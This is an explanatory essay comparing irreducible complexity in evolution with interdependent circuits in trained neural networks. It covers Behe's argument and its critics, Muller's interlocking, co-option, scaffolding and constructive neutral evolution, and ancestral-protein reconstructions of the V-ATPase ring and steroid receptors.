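# Interlocking parts in evolution and in trained neural networks

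## Why parts that are useless alone look impossible to build step by step

Many biological systems work only when several parts are present together. Blood clots through a chain of proteins, each of which activates the next, and a mouse that lacks one of the main proteins bleeds. Some computations inside trained neural networks also need two or more components working together, and fail if any of them is missing. Natural selection produced the biological systems, and gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a neural network, produced the computations. Both processes work through small changes, and neither preserves a change because it will be useful later.

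Suppose a system needs parts A and B, and either part alone is useless. An organism with only A does no better than one with neither, so selection does nothing to spread A. The same holds for B. An organism with both would do better, but that requires two changes at once, and a system of ten such parts would require ten changes at once. It is therefore unclear how the first part would get built.

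This puzzle was raised before Darwin published his theory. According to the University of Utah's *Irreducible Complexity*, the French anatomist Georges Cuvier argued against evolution in the early 19th century by claiming that no part of an animal could change unless the others changed too. In 1866 Charles Pritchard, a schoolmaster who had taught Darwin's sons, applied the argument to the eye. He argued that if one surface of the lens changed by accident, sight would improve only if the other surface changed at the same moment, and in just one of millions of possible ways.

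### Darwin's test and Behe's argument

Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that his theory "would absolutely break down" if anyone could show a complex organ that "numerous, successive, slight modifications" could not have formed. He knew of no such organ. He also warned against concluding too quickly that an organ could not have formed this way, since an organ can serve two purposes at once and can change its purpose over time.

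The modern version of the challenge comes from Michael Behe, a biochemist and advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent agent planned some features of living things. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), Behe accepts that a retina and a lens can each work alone. He quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who knew a woman who had no lenses in her eyes after cataract surgery but could still tell when she was about to walk into a wall. Instead of the eye, Behe bases his case on molecules, where he thinks the parts are few enough to list.

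There he defines an irreducibly complex system as "a single system composed of several well-matched, interacting parts" that contribute to a basic function, where removing any one part makes the system effectively stop working. His example is a mousetrap with a platform, a hammer, a spring, a catch and a holding bar. The hammer lies loose without the spring, and the trap snaps shut as soon as the owner lets go if either the catch or the bar is missing.

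The definition requires parts to be "well-matched", and Behe (2000) relied on this requirement in *Self-Organization and Irreducibly Complex Systems*. Two critics had offered a self-oscillating chemical reaction as a natural case of irreducible complexity. Behe replied that many different chemicals can play each role in that reaction, much as a lever and a fulcrum can have almost any shape. Thrombin, a clotting protein, is far more selective. It cuts one particular bond in its target and leaves almost all of the hundreds of thousands of similar bonds around it intact.

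From the definition Behe argues roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection can favour only systems that already work.
2. An irreducibly complex system that lacks a part does not perform its function.
3. So selection cannot have built the system directly, by improving that same function through the same mechanism.
4. An indirect route remains possible, but it becomes rapidly less likely as the number of interacting parts grows.
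5. So gradual evolution is a very poor explanation of systems with many such parts.

In Behe's sense, a mousetrap would have evolved by a direct route if it began as a worse mousetrap of the same design. It would have evolved by an indirect route if its ancestor did a different job, or did the same job in a different way. Behe also requires the ancestor to be a *physical* precursor, meaning that small alterations could turn it into the later system, which makes indirect routes look harder. A glue trap also catches mice, but nobody can convert it into a spring trap a little at a time. A bicycle is not a physical precursor of a motorcycle, because it has no part that a slight change would make into a fuel tank.

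The claim about direct routes is close to true by definition, so it excludes very little. Dunkelberg (2003), in *Irreducible Complexity Demystified*, observes that a precursor missing one of the parts necessarily lacks only the function under discussion. It may do something else, since even a single protein does something. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that indirect routes are improbable, which Dunkelberg complains that Behe asserts without evidence. Behe's later essay *Molecular Machines* (1998) omits even that claim and concludes that every route fails because the direct one does. His example is the cilium, a beating hair on the surface of many cells. It has protein filaments, a motor protein that slides them past each other, and connecting proteins that turn the sliding into bending. Behe writes that because the cilium needs all of these, it cannot have had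 functional precursors, and natural selection cannot have produced it.

Biologists reject the argument, and in December 2005 a US federal court did too, when it ruled against the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, which had brought intelligent design into biology classes. The judge found that peer-reviewed research had refuted Behe's claim and that the scientific community had rejected it. He also found that Behe's definition ruled out, without argument, the possibility that a precursor had once done another job, as the bones of the mammalian middle ear did when they were jawbones. The ruling added that even if such an argument were sound, it would count against evolution but would not support design. On his Lehigh profile page, *Michael Behe*, Behe still maintains the argument and notes that neither the university nor his department endorses it.

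The puzzle is still interesting if we reject the conclusion about design. A biologist who is certain that the cilium evolved would like to know how, and a researcher who finds a working mechanism of several parts inside a neural network would like to know how it formed.

### The same puzzle in a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. For example, a model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able".

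Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of error. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61.

*Gradient descent* changes all of a network's weights at once, each by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $(w-3)^2$. At $w=1$ the loss is 4 and its slope is −4, so raising $w$ will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.4 to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. Gradient descent then recalculates the slope and takes another step. In a real network, the *gradient* is the list of these slopes, one for each weight. A weight with a slope of zero doesn't move, no matter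 how useful it might become once other weights have changed.

Most current language models are *transformers*, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. For instance, the stream at "bank" may start with little more than which word it is, and an early layer may add that "river" came just before it.

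Layers contain two main kinds of component. Small feed-forward networks work on each position separately. *Attention heads* move information between positions, and most of the story of circuits is about them. At each position a head computes, from the residual stream, a *query* (what this position is looking for), a *key* (what this position offers to others) and a *value* (what it will pass on if another position attends to it). Each is a short list of numbers. To compare a query $q$ with the key $k_j$ at position $j$, the head multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. It then turns these scores into proportions and mixes the values accordingly:

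$$\text{result} = W_O \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}}$$

(Real models also scale the scores down before taking exponentials.) The last step, the *output* matrix $W_O$, determines how the mixed values enter the residual stream. In "The cat slept because it", if the query at "it" scores 4 against the key at "cat" and 0 against the keys at the other four tokens, about 93% of the mixture comes from "cat", and the stream at "it" now carries information about the cat.

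A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known example, the induction circuit, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position. A head in a later layer uses those copies to continue a phrase that has appeared before.

The later head can't do its work until the earlier head writes something for it to read. In this computation, the earlier head's output doesn't lower the loss until some later component reads it. This raises the question of which head gets a useful gradient first. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute by taking them apart, have asked this about circuits, and Neel Nanda and colleagues have compared the problem to the evolution of the eye.

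### Dependence and reachability

The statement that a system "needs all its parts" can mean two things. It can mean *dependence*, that removing any part makes the finished system fail. It can also mean *unreachability*, that no series of small steps, each of a kind that the process would actually take, leads from an available starting point to the finished system. Unreachability is a claim about every path that could have led to the system, while dependence is only about the system as it stands now.

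A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows that removing parts from a finished network cannot reveal whether small steps could have built it. The network's output is $ab$ and the right answer is 1, so the loss is $(1-ab)^2$. When $a=b=1$, the loss is zero. Setting either weight to zero raises the loss to 1, the same as setting both to zero, so each weight is useless without the other. Yet gradient descent can reach a solution from $a=b=0.1$. The slope for each weight is about −0.2 there, so both weights grow, and at first the growth of each makes the slope for the other steeper. If training starts at $a=b=0$ instead, both slopes are zero and the weights never change. Whether small steps can reach the solution therefore depends on where training starts.

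Biologists test dependence by disabling genes, and neural network researchers test it by ablation, which means switching off a component to see what the network loses. But removing one part at a time from a five-part system produces only five versions, and the system's real ancestors need not be among them. TalkOrigins, an archive of essays on evolution and its critics, traces Behe's error to the premise that direct, gradual evolution proceeds by adding parts. Evolution can also change or remove parts.

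Behe (2001), in *Reply to My Critics*, concedes an "asymmetry" between his definition, which is about removing a part from a working system, and the task of natural selection, which is to bring the parts together. He hoped to repair this in future work, but the Dover judge remarked four years later that he had not. In the same article he narrowed the definition to systems that *necessarily* have several parts. He was responding to a scenario, which the geneticist H. Allen Orr had taken from Hermann Muller, in which a part that is at first merely helpful later becomes essential. Behe argues that a flagellum, the rotating tail with which many bacteria swim, needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor, so no single part could have begun by swimming badly. He may be right, but this rules out only the direct route, because a part that cannot swim alone may have had another function.

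A stone arch is the simplest case of a dependent structure that people build one piece at a time. Korthof, in *Does Irreducible Complexity refute neo-Darwinism?*, uses it to separate the state of a system from its origin. A finished arch falls if one stone is removed, but builders lay the stones on temporary supports and then take the supports away. Those supports are a *scaffold*, a structure that something else needs while it is being built but not afterwards. Removing stones from the finished arch would not reveal that there had been a scaffold. Builders put up a scaffold because they have the arch in mind, whereas evolution would need one that was there for some other reason.

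The Venus flytrap shows how evolution can get around this problem. Its two hinged lobes close when an insect touches the trigger hairs, and spines along the edges keep the insect from escaping. Dunkelberg argues that the trap needs all of these parts. Its relatives the sundews catch insects with glue, then slowly bend their sticky tentacles, and often the leaf itself, around the prey. Darwin thought that the flytrap descended from a plant of this sort, and genetic work supports him. On that account, the ancestor was a working glue trap rather than a flytrap with a part missing. Its leaf was already catching food while the other parts changed, and the flytrap lost the glue.

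Mice without fibrinogen, the raw material of the clot, cannot clot their blood. Behe is right that this experiment, along with similar ones on two other proteins, shows that clotting depends on these proteins. The Dover court also heard testimony that dolphins and whales clot their blood without one component of the clotting cascade, and puffer fish without three. These findings do not conflict with the mouse experiments, which removed different proteins. The findings from dolphins, whales and puffer fish show that a smaller cascade works, but they don't show how its core arose.

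Dunkelberg's example of an indirect route with a short history is a soil bacterium that feeds on pentachlorophenol, a toxic wood preservative in use since the 1930s and not known to occur in nature. The bacterium needs three enzymes in succession to break it down. Its ancestors already used the first and third on milder natural compounds, and the second had a different job in the cell. The new step was probably a mutation that made the cell produce the second enzyme all the time, so that it was available for the new task. The first and second enzymes handle the pollutant slightly better than their counterparts in related strains do, but far less well than an old, well-adapted system would, which suggests a recent origin. The evidence is circumstantial, and three enzymes are far fewer than the dozens of proteins in a flagellum. Still, the pathway fails if any one of its enzymes is missing,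 and a single change in when the cell makes one of them may have been enough to complete it.

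## How helpful parts become necessary, from Muller to neutral evolution

Hermann Muller, a geneticist who later won a Nobel Prize, had an answer to this puzzle in 1918, almost eighty years before Behe's book. He came to it while trying to explain why so many mutations were lethal in the fruit flies he studied.

In about a paragraph of a 78-page paper, Muller argued that any animal alive today is the product of thousands of past mutations, each of which spread because of its effect in a body that earlier mutations had already shaped. As further changes came to rely on them, many features that were "originally merely an asset finally became necessary". Losing or even slightly altering one of these features would then probably kill the animal. Muller therefore expected very many mutations to be lethal and most of the rest to be harmful. He probably overestimated how many are, since many changes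 to DNA have little or no effect, but his account of how a useful feature becomes necessary doesn't depend on that estimate.

In 1939 Muller used the same idea to explain why evolution seldom reverses. Once a new structure is established, later mutations survive only if they work alongside it, and some work only because of it. Eventually, he wrote, the structure "can no longer be withdrawn with impunity" (reprinted in the TalkOrigins Archive). This is *entrenchment*, in which a change becomes hard to reverse because later changes depend on it.

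People disagree about whether Muller meant the same thing as Behe. The biologist Douglas Theobald, who wrote the TalkOrigins Archive essay, thinks that Muller predicted exactly the systems Behe describes, and would rename them "Mullerian interlocking complexity". The mathematician Peter Nyikos, posting on Usenet as pnyikos (2011) in *Predictions "by evolutionary theory"?*, objected that Muller was writing about animals that die, while Behe writes about molecular machines that stop working. He added that Muller said only that many parts become necessary, not all. Another participant replied that Behe's definition doesn't mention molecules. Behe had made a distinction much like Nyikos's in 2001, when he denied that a whole organ such as a lung counts as a "single system". But Orr, in *Darwin v. Intelligent Design (Again)*, his 1996 review of Behe's book, pointed out that the book endorses an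 old description of the heart, which is also a whole organ, as irreducibly complex.

Nyikos is right that the two ideas differ. An animal may die without its lungs even if the lungs could work without some of their own parts. But Muller's mechanism requires only that one part comes to rely on another, which can happen with proteins as well as organs. *Interlocking complexity* is therefore a reasonable name for the mutual dependence that Behe calls irreducible, when we regard it as an expected product of evolution.

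### Adding a part and making it necessary

Orr restates Muller's idea with two parts, noting that "there's no guarantee that improvements will remain mere improvements". Part A does some job, perhaps badly, and part B appears later and helps. Then A, or something else, changes in a way that makes B indispensable.

Suppose protein A does its job at 60% of the best possible rate. Protein B then starts sticking to A and steadies it, which raises the rate to 80%. An animal without B could still survive at 60%. Later, a mutation changes A so that it works at 100% with B attached and not at all without B. Selection favours this mutation because B is already there, but the same mutation would have been disastrous before B began sticking to A. Removing either protein now stops the job, even though the job was done at every stage of this history.

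Orr's biological example is the lung. Breathing air was at first only an advantage, which let some animals exploit dry land. Their descendants then evolved other traits, such as limbs for walking, and came to need lungs to survive. Behe objects that lungs and limbs don't form a single system, and that a land animal's lungs keep working if it loses a leg. Given his definition, the objection is fair, and it makes the lung a poor example of a machine with interlocking parts. Orr's comparison with computer programs is better. A programmer adds a line to make a program faster, then writes other code that depends on it. The program works after every edit, but deleting that line would now break it.

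Theobald calls the process of adding a part and then making it necessary the "Mullerian two-step." His illustration in the TalkOrigins Archive is a bridge that begins as three stones in a row. The builder lays a long flat stone over all three and then takes out the middle one, and people can cross at every stage.

| Stage | Stones in place | Middle stone | Top stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Three in a row | Needed | Not there yet |
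| Add a part | Three in a row, with a flat stone on top | Could go | Could go |
| Make it necessary | Two outer stones, with a flat stone on top | Gone | Needed |

The last step removes a stone, so the bridge is a counterexample to Behe's premise that direct, gradual evolution only adds parts. Taking the top stone off the finished bridge leaves two stones with a gap that nobody could cross, but that arrangement was never a stage in the building.

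The bridge example proves a little less than Theobald suggests. The original row also needed its middle stone, because otherwise the finished bridge wouldn't need its top stone. The top stone therefore replaced the middle one as a necessary part, and the number of necessary stones stayed at three. Behe might also say that a slab across a gap works by a different mechanism from a row of stones, which would make the route indirect in his terms. The protein example avoids both problems, since A does the same job in much the same way throughout, and the number of necessary proteins rises from one to two.

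### Interlocking, co-option and scaffolding

Biologists have two other standard answers to Behe, and people often confuse the three. The National Center for Science Education's *The Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2006) treats them separately, which makes it easier to see what each one explains.

In *interlocking*, a system keeps its function while its parts come to depend on each other more. Some of the best examples involve ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions as enzymes do. The enzyme RNase P, which helps process another kind of RNA in the cell, consists of RNA and protein. The RNA does the cutting and can work without the protein, though much more slowly. A protein that binds RNA indiscriminately made another ribozyme 10 to 20 times more active in a test tube, so a protein can be a helpful part B without having adapted to its partner. Researchers have also evolved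 ribozymes in the laboratory that depend on a protein. These experiments show that both steps, a part helping and a part becoming necessary, are chemically possible, but not that any particular natural system took them.

*Co-option* is the use of an existing part for a new function. The Krebs cycle, a ring of chemical reactions through which cells extract energy from food, could have come together this way from chemistry that cells were already using. The cycle looks difficult to evolve because half of it would not do the same job, but researchers found that its enzymes and intermediate stages had other functions.

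Orr doubts that co-option can be a general answer. He compares the wholesale recruitment of parts to hoping that half of a car's transmission will help out with the airbags. This is a good objection to any story in which many parts change function at once and happen to fit together. It's much weaker against the recruitment of one enzyme at a time, as in the bacterium that eats pentachlorophenol. The National Center for Science Education also gives cases, including butterfly eyespots and feathers, in which a group of genes already linked by common controls seems to have taken on a new function as a unit.

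*Scaffolding* explains a system by a support that has since disappeared, as with the stone arch, an example the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith used in the 1980s. In a cell, the support is more likely to be a spare part than a temporary frame. A pathway with several enzymes whose abilities overlap can lose one without harm, and perhaps another, until the remaining enzymes have no backup and losing any of them is fatal. Niall Shanks and Karl Joplin, the critics who confronted Behe with the oscillating chemical reaction, call this overlap *redundant complexity*. Behe has conceded that it exists, according to the National Center for Science Education.

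William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who defends intelligent design, argued in 2004 that scaffolding only postpones the problem. He wrote that the finished system's function can't arise until all of its core parts are in place, with or without a scaffold. The stone bridge is a counterexample. People were already crossing on the middle stone before the flat stone was added. The middle stone is a scaffold, and the flat stone is a part that became necessary, so a single history can include both scaffolding and interlocking.

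In all three cases, removing a part stops the finished system from working, so biologists need evidence about ancestors to tell the cases apart.

| Answer | What the ancestor was like | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking | It did the same job, but could do without the part | Relatives that manage without the part, or an ancestral partner that works alone |
| Co-option | It had the parts, but used them for something else | Relatives of the parts doing other jobs in lineages that never had the system |
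| Scaffolding | It did the job with the help of a part that has since gone | Relatives that still have the lost part, or remains of its gene |

A scaffold is usually the hardest to establish, because the most important evidence has disappeared. Orr similarly notes that revising a program tends to erase the clues to how it was written. Duplicate genes leave more evidence. Myoglobin carries oxygen in muscle and haemoglobin carries it in blood, and both are now necessary. Their genes arose when one ancestral gene was copied, so some ancestor lived without the second copy.

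In *The Sterility of Darwinism*, his 1997 reply to Orr, Behe argues that similar genes may indicate common ancestry but don't show that natural selection built anything. That's correct, and it applies to the table as well. Evidence about ancestors can show which parts came first and what they did, but it doesn't by itself show whether each change spread because it was useful.

### Dependence without any advantage

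Each change in the protein example was an improvement, but Muller's argument doesn't require this. In 1939 he wrote that a new character might become established "with or without the aid of selection". Mutations can also spread by *drift*, when the organisms that carry them leave more descendants by chance.

Drift may sound too feeble to build anything, since most new mutations with no effect on survival soon die out. In a population of $N$ animals, each with two copies of a gene, such a mutation has a chance of only $1/(2N)$ of eventually replacing every other version. But a larger population also produces more mutations. If each copy mutates with probability $u$ per generation, the population produces $2Nu$ new mutations, and the rate at which they take over is

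$$2Nu \times \frac{1}{2N} = u.$$

Population size cancels out, so harmless changes accumulate at the same rate as they arise in a single copy of the gene.

Arlin Stoltzfus proposed in *On the Possibility of Constructive Neutral Evolution* (1999) that a system can become more complex as its parts come to depend on each other, even if the organism gains no fitness at any step. He called this *constructive neutral evolution*. Suppose a copying error duplicates a gene that does two jobs. One copy then loses the ability to do the first job, which does no harm because the other copy still does it. Later the other copy loses the ability to do the second job. The organism now needs two genes to do what one used to do, and it's no better off.

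The same thing can happen to proteins A and B. This time A works at 100% by itself, and B starts sticking to it without changing that rate. Then a mutation damages A so that it works only with B attached. Because B is already attached, A still works at 100%, and the damaged version can spread by drift. Stoltzfus and others call B's unused ability to help *excess capacity*.

We might expect drift to undo this dependence as often as it creates it. The difficulty is that there are usually more ways to break something than to repair it, and dependence can accumulate in many places. Suppose a gene has $n$ places that can each be intact or broken, and that some helper makes the broken ones harmless. If places break at rate $b$ and mutations repair them at rate $r$, then after a long time the chance that all of them are intact is

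$$\left(\frac{r}{b+r}\right)^n.$$

The organism can safely lose the helper only when every place is intact. With ten places and equal rates of breaking and repair, the chance of this is about one in a thousand. If breaking is three times as common as repair, it's about one in a million, so the organism will nearly always need the helper. Biologists compare the process to a ratchet, although any single step could in principle be reversed.

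RNA editing is probably the clearest candidate in nature. Kinetoplastids are single-celled organisms that include the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. Many genes in their mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy, don't encode a usable protein. The cell copies these genes into RNA and then corrects the copies, adding thousands of letters in all and deleting several hundred. The editing machinery can have more than 70 proteins and uses short pieces of RNA to locate the corrections. The cell would not need this machinery if its DNA already had the right letters.

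It's tempting to think that the errors came first and that editing evolved to correct them. But an organism with thousands of errors in important genes and no way to edit them would have died. Patrick Covello and Michael Gray offered a different account in *On the Evolution of RNA Editing* (1993), in which the order is reversed:

1. The cell happens to have some machinery that can alter RNA.
2. A mutation removes a letter from a gene, and the machinery restores it in the RNA copy, so the mutation does no harm.
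3. The mutation spreads by drift, and others like it follow.
4. The cell can no longer survive without the machinery.

The distribution of editing fits this account. Most organisms lack it, the lineages that have it are scattered, and land plants have a different kind, which suggests that it arose late and more than once. Still, the argument is mainly about the order of events. It doesn't prove that editing has never been useful, and it doesn't explain why the first cell to edit its RNA had machinery that could do so. If that machinery had another job, editing began by co-option.

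Gray and colleagues argued in *Irremediable Complexity?* (2010) that the same ratchet could explain why many of the cell's molecular machines seem to have more parts than their jobs require. One of these is the spliceosome, which removes *introns*, stretches of RNA that interrupt the instructions for a protein. Some introns can cut themselves out, though inside cells they generally need help from proteins. Once a cell had molecules that could help, introns could lose the ability to remove themselves and still survive. The spliceosome's five small RNAs probably descend from self-cutting introns that broke into pieces.

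Some biologists, including Eugene Koonin, want to treat constructive neutral evolution as the default explanation for complexity, so that anyone who claims a complicated feature evolved because it was useful has to show it. This is a sensible guard against invented benefits, but it only determines who has to produce the evidence. The theory also starts with a working system and explains how the number of necessary parts can grow, not why the system works at all.

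### The replies of Behe and Dembski

Behe objects to this starting point in his 1997 reply, asking which part of a mousetrap is supposed to be Orr's part A, the one that initially does some of the job. He argues that Muller's mechanism can't begin until something works, and no single part of a mousetrap, such as the spring or the holding bar, can catch a mouse by itself.

Behe is right about the mousetrap. If a biological system can't do its job with fewer than three parts, interlocking can't explain the first three, which would have to evolve by an indirect route. Interlocking can explain how the system then went from three necessary parts to thirty.

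In 2001 Behe went further and accepted that Orr's scenario could happen with molecules. Much like the example above, he imagined a protein with weak activity, a second protein that steadies it, and later mutations that leave the first protein useless by itself. He added the word "necessarily" to his definition to exclude such cases, but this makes the definition much harder to apply. Disabling genes one at a time can't show whether a system belongs in the restricted class, because a system that became interlocked by Orr's route also stops working when one of its genes is disabled. Someone would have to show that no simpler version could ever have done the job.

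In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, a 2002 response to Orr, Dembski says, like Behe, that logic rules out only direct routes. He calls a route indirect if the function changes along the way, and thinks nobody has found such a route to an irreducibly complex biochemical system. He classifies Orr's scenario as indirect. By his own definition this is a mistake, because part A can do the same job throughout, which would make the scenario a direct route of the kind that logic was supposed to rule out.

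Dembski sees part of the problem. He admits that Behe considered only removing a part, and overlooked removing one part and modifying the others. He therefore also requires that nothing simpler could perform the function well enough to be useful. Like Behe's "necessarily", this requirement excludes simpler precursors by definition, and someone still has to find out which real systems meet it. It also does not exclude precursors that were more complicated, like the bridge when it had four stones.

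Dembski's complaint about evidence is more serious. Orr had summed up their exchange by imagining Behe saying that Darwinism can't produce these systems, Orr explaining how it can, and Dembski protesting that a mere possibility is "a risibly low standard". Dembski replies that Orr's explanation is only a sketch about parts labelled with letters. He wants a detailed, testable reconstruction of how some actual system could have evolved, though he doesn't ask for an exact history.

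I think Orr and Dembski are each right about a different claim. Orr answers the claim that gradual evolution cannot produce a certain kind of system, because he gives one coherent way it could. But his argument doesn't show how the clotting cascade or anything else did evolve, and biologists who want to know that need the evidence Dembski asks for. Still, the lack of a detailed history is a poor reason to doubt that there was one. The physicist Howard Van Till, whom the National Center for Science Education quotes, points out that a hypothesis may lack a complete causal story and still be a plausible application of mechanisms that scientists partly understand. Such mechanisms include duplication, drift and the loss of spare parts.

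Behe and Dembski do not hold design to the same standard. Behe writes that a claim of design doesn't specify how something was assembled, and that if the designer was God, the mechanism may remain unknown forever. Dembski's positive argument is that people are known to build irreducibly complex machines. This shows that intelligence can produce such machines, but design in the cell also remains only a possibility until someone shows that a designer was at work there.

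Barry Hall deleted the gene for an enzyme that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose, and another enzyme, which could already break lactose down slightly, evolved to replace it. The biologist Kenneth Miller presented this as the evolution of an irreducibly complex system. Behe objected that Hall had removed only one part of the system. He also noted that Hall had to add a chemical to make the bacteria produce the protein that lets lactose into the cell, and that the evolved strains did not grow on lactose without the chemical. These are good objections to Miller's description, because the experiment shows the co-option of one enzyme into an existing system, with some support from the experimenter. Biologists have since run a better test of Muller's idea by recovering the ancestors of proteins that now depend on each other and checking whether they once worked alone.

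## Reconstructed proteins that came to depend on each other

No protein survives from hundreds of millions of years ago, but biologists can work out roughly what one was like through *ancestral protein reconstruction*. They compare the amino acid sequences of related modern proteins to infer the sequence of their common ancestor, then make a gene that encodes the ancestor, put the gene into living cells and test what the protein does.

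Researchers infer the ancestral protein one position at a time. Suppose three species descend separately from one ancestor, and at one position two have the amino acid valine and the third has phenylalanine. For simplicity, suppose also that no other amino acid can occur there and that each lineage had a 10% chance of switching. If the ancestor had valine, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. If it had phenylalanine, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009. If we had no reason to favour either beforehand, valine is therefore nine times as likely, with a probability of 90%. Real calculations account for all twenty amino acids, how readily each one replaces each of the others, and the different lengths of the branches in the family tree.

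The most probable sequence for a whole protein is likely to contain a few mistakes, so researchers also make versions with other plausible amino acids at the doubtful positions and check whether the results change. The review *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* calls this direct approach the "gold standard" for testing whether a system became more complex without any advantage.

### A ring that came to need a third protein

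The V-ATPase is a pump that makes compartments of the cell acidic by moving protons into them. It includes a rotating ring of proteins in the membrane. In animals and most other organisms with complex cells, the ring contains two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi it also contains a third, Vma11, and a yeast cell that lacks any one of the three has no working pump.

In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues compared 139 sequences from this protein family to find out how fungi came to need Vma11. They inferred that Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene, which a copying error duplicated at least about 800 million years ago. They made the protein that this gene encoded before the duplication, which they call Anc.3-11. They also made an ancestral Vma16 and early versions of Vma3 and Vma11 from the last common ancestor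 of all fungi.

Yeast without a working pump cannot grow on a medium high in calcium chloride, so the researchers deleted ring genes from yeast, added reconstructed ones and looked for growth. Anc.3-11 restored growth in yeast without Vma3 and also in yeast without Vma11, so one ancestral protein could do both jobs. It partly restored growth in yeast that had neither. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that had none of the three modern proteins, which shows that a ring made from two ancient proteins can replace the modern ring made from three.

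The early Vma3 restored growth only in yeast that lacked modern Vma3, and the early Vma11 only in yeast that lacked modern Vma11. Yeast that lacked both modern proteins needed both early ones to grow fully. Between the duplication and the last common ancestor of fungi, each copy had lost an ability that Anc.3-11 had.

The early Vma3 and Vma11 had each lost the ability to bind certain neighbours. The ring contains a single Vma16, so one protein must bind its clockwise side and another its anticlockwise side, and the two contacts are different. Finnigan and colleagues fused each ancestral protein to one side of Vma16 or the other. Anc.3-11 worked on both sides, but the early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side and the early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side. A modern fungal ring needs Vma11 because Vma3 can no longer fill the position on the anticlockwise side of Vma16.

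The early Vma3 differs from Anc.3-11 by 25 amino acids and the early Vma11 by 31, but a single change in each lineage reproduces much of the loss of function. Replacing the valine at position 15 of Anc.3-11 with phenylalanine (V15F) left the protein unable to do Vma3's job. Replacing the methionine at position 22 with isoleucine (M22I) greatly weakened its ability to do Vma11's job but left its ability to do Vma3's intact. Some of the weakened ability remained, so other mutations probably contributed.

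These steps fit Muller's pattern of adding a part and then making it necessary, except that the second step took two losses:

| Stage | What the copies could do | What the cell could have lost | Kinds of protein needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duplication | One protein fills every place beside Vma16 | Nothing | 2 |
| Add a part | Two identical copies each fill every place | Either copy | 2 |
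| First loss | One copy can no longer bind the clockwise side | The damaged copy | 2 |
| Second loss makes it necessary | The other copy can no longer bind the anticlockwise side | Nothing | 3 |

The experiments do not show which loss came first, so the order in the table is only one possibility. In either order, the first copy to lose an ability remained dispensable until the other copy lost the complementary ability.

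The ring is a good candidate for constructive neutral evolution because the added part need not have improved anything, but selection may still have played a role. Finnigan and colleagues scored growth on a scale from no growth to six, which matches normal yeast. Anc.3-11 scored four in yeast without Vma3 and only two in yeast without Vma11, while each of its specialised descendants scored six in its own role. V15F also raised the score for Vma11's role from two to four. Specialising may therefore have been an improvement. But Anc.3-11 had to work with modern proteins that had kept changing for hundreds of millions of years, and this alone could explain its lower scores. The researchers accept that fitness may have risen, but they found no sign that Vma11 had gained a new function. Their results show that losses are enough to explain the extra part, but don't rule out other changes.

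In 2012, Finnigan and colleagues took the ring to have six members, but the later *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* counts ten. The argument still holds because the fungal ring has one Vma11 and one Vma16 on either count. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* offers evidence that fungi were not unique. It reports at least eight other duplications whose sequences resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11. This evidence comes from sequences rather than growth tests, but it's what we would expect if this kind of dependence arises easily. Suzuki, Furukawa and colleagues (2025) used ancestral reconstruction on the stationary ring of a related ATPase in *Functional and structural characterization of F1‐ATPase with common ancestral core domains*.

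This history starts with a ring that already worked. Vma16 and Anc.3-11 descend from an earlier duplication, so a ring of one protein may have become a ring of two in the same way, but the yeast experiments did not test that.

### A receptor older than its hormone

Hormones and their receptors pose a similar puzzle. Aldosterone controls salt balance in land vertebrates by activating a protein called the mineralocorticoid receptor. Neither the hormone nor a receptor that responded only to it would do anything without the other, so it seems that the two would have had to appear together.

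In 2006 Bridgham, Carroll and Thornton reconstructed the common ancestor of this receptor and its close relative, the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to the stress hormone cortisol. According to *The Final Adventures of the Blind Locksmith*, by the science journalist Carl Zimmer (2006), the ancestor is about 450 million years old and responded to cortisol, aldosterone and a third hormone called DOC. Yet aldosterone appeared only tens of millions of years later, in land vertebrates. Living lampreys, which are jawless fish, also support this result, because their receptor responds to aldosterone. *Novel Evolution of Mineralocorticoid Receptor in Humans Compared to Chimpanzees* reports the lamprey finding, but dates the ancestral receptor to about 550 million years ago.

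The ancient receptor probably responded to DOC in living animals, and it could bind aldosterone because the two molecules have similar shapes. When a change to an enzyme allowed land vertebrates to make aldosterone, they already had a receptor for it. The old receptor took on a new hormone, which is an example of co-option.

After a duplication of the ancestral gene, one copy became the glucocorticoid receptor, which lost its response to aldosterone but kept its response to cortisol. Two mutations account for most of this change, and their order matters. In the ancestral receptor, L111Q alone nearly eliminated the response to aldosterone, cortisol and a third hormone, DOC. S106P alone weakened the responses to aldosterone and cortisol but left a strong response to DOC. Adding L111Q after S106P weakened the response to aldosterone further and restored the response to cortisol. *An epistatic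 ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton, 2009) explains that S106P shifts a coil of the protein, called helix 7, which brings position 111 close to the hormone. L111Q can then form a bond with a part of cortisol that the other two hormones lack.

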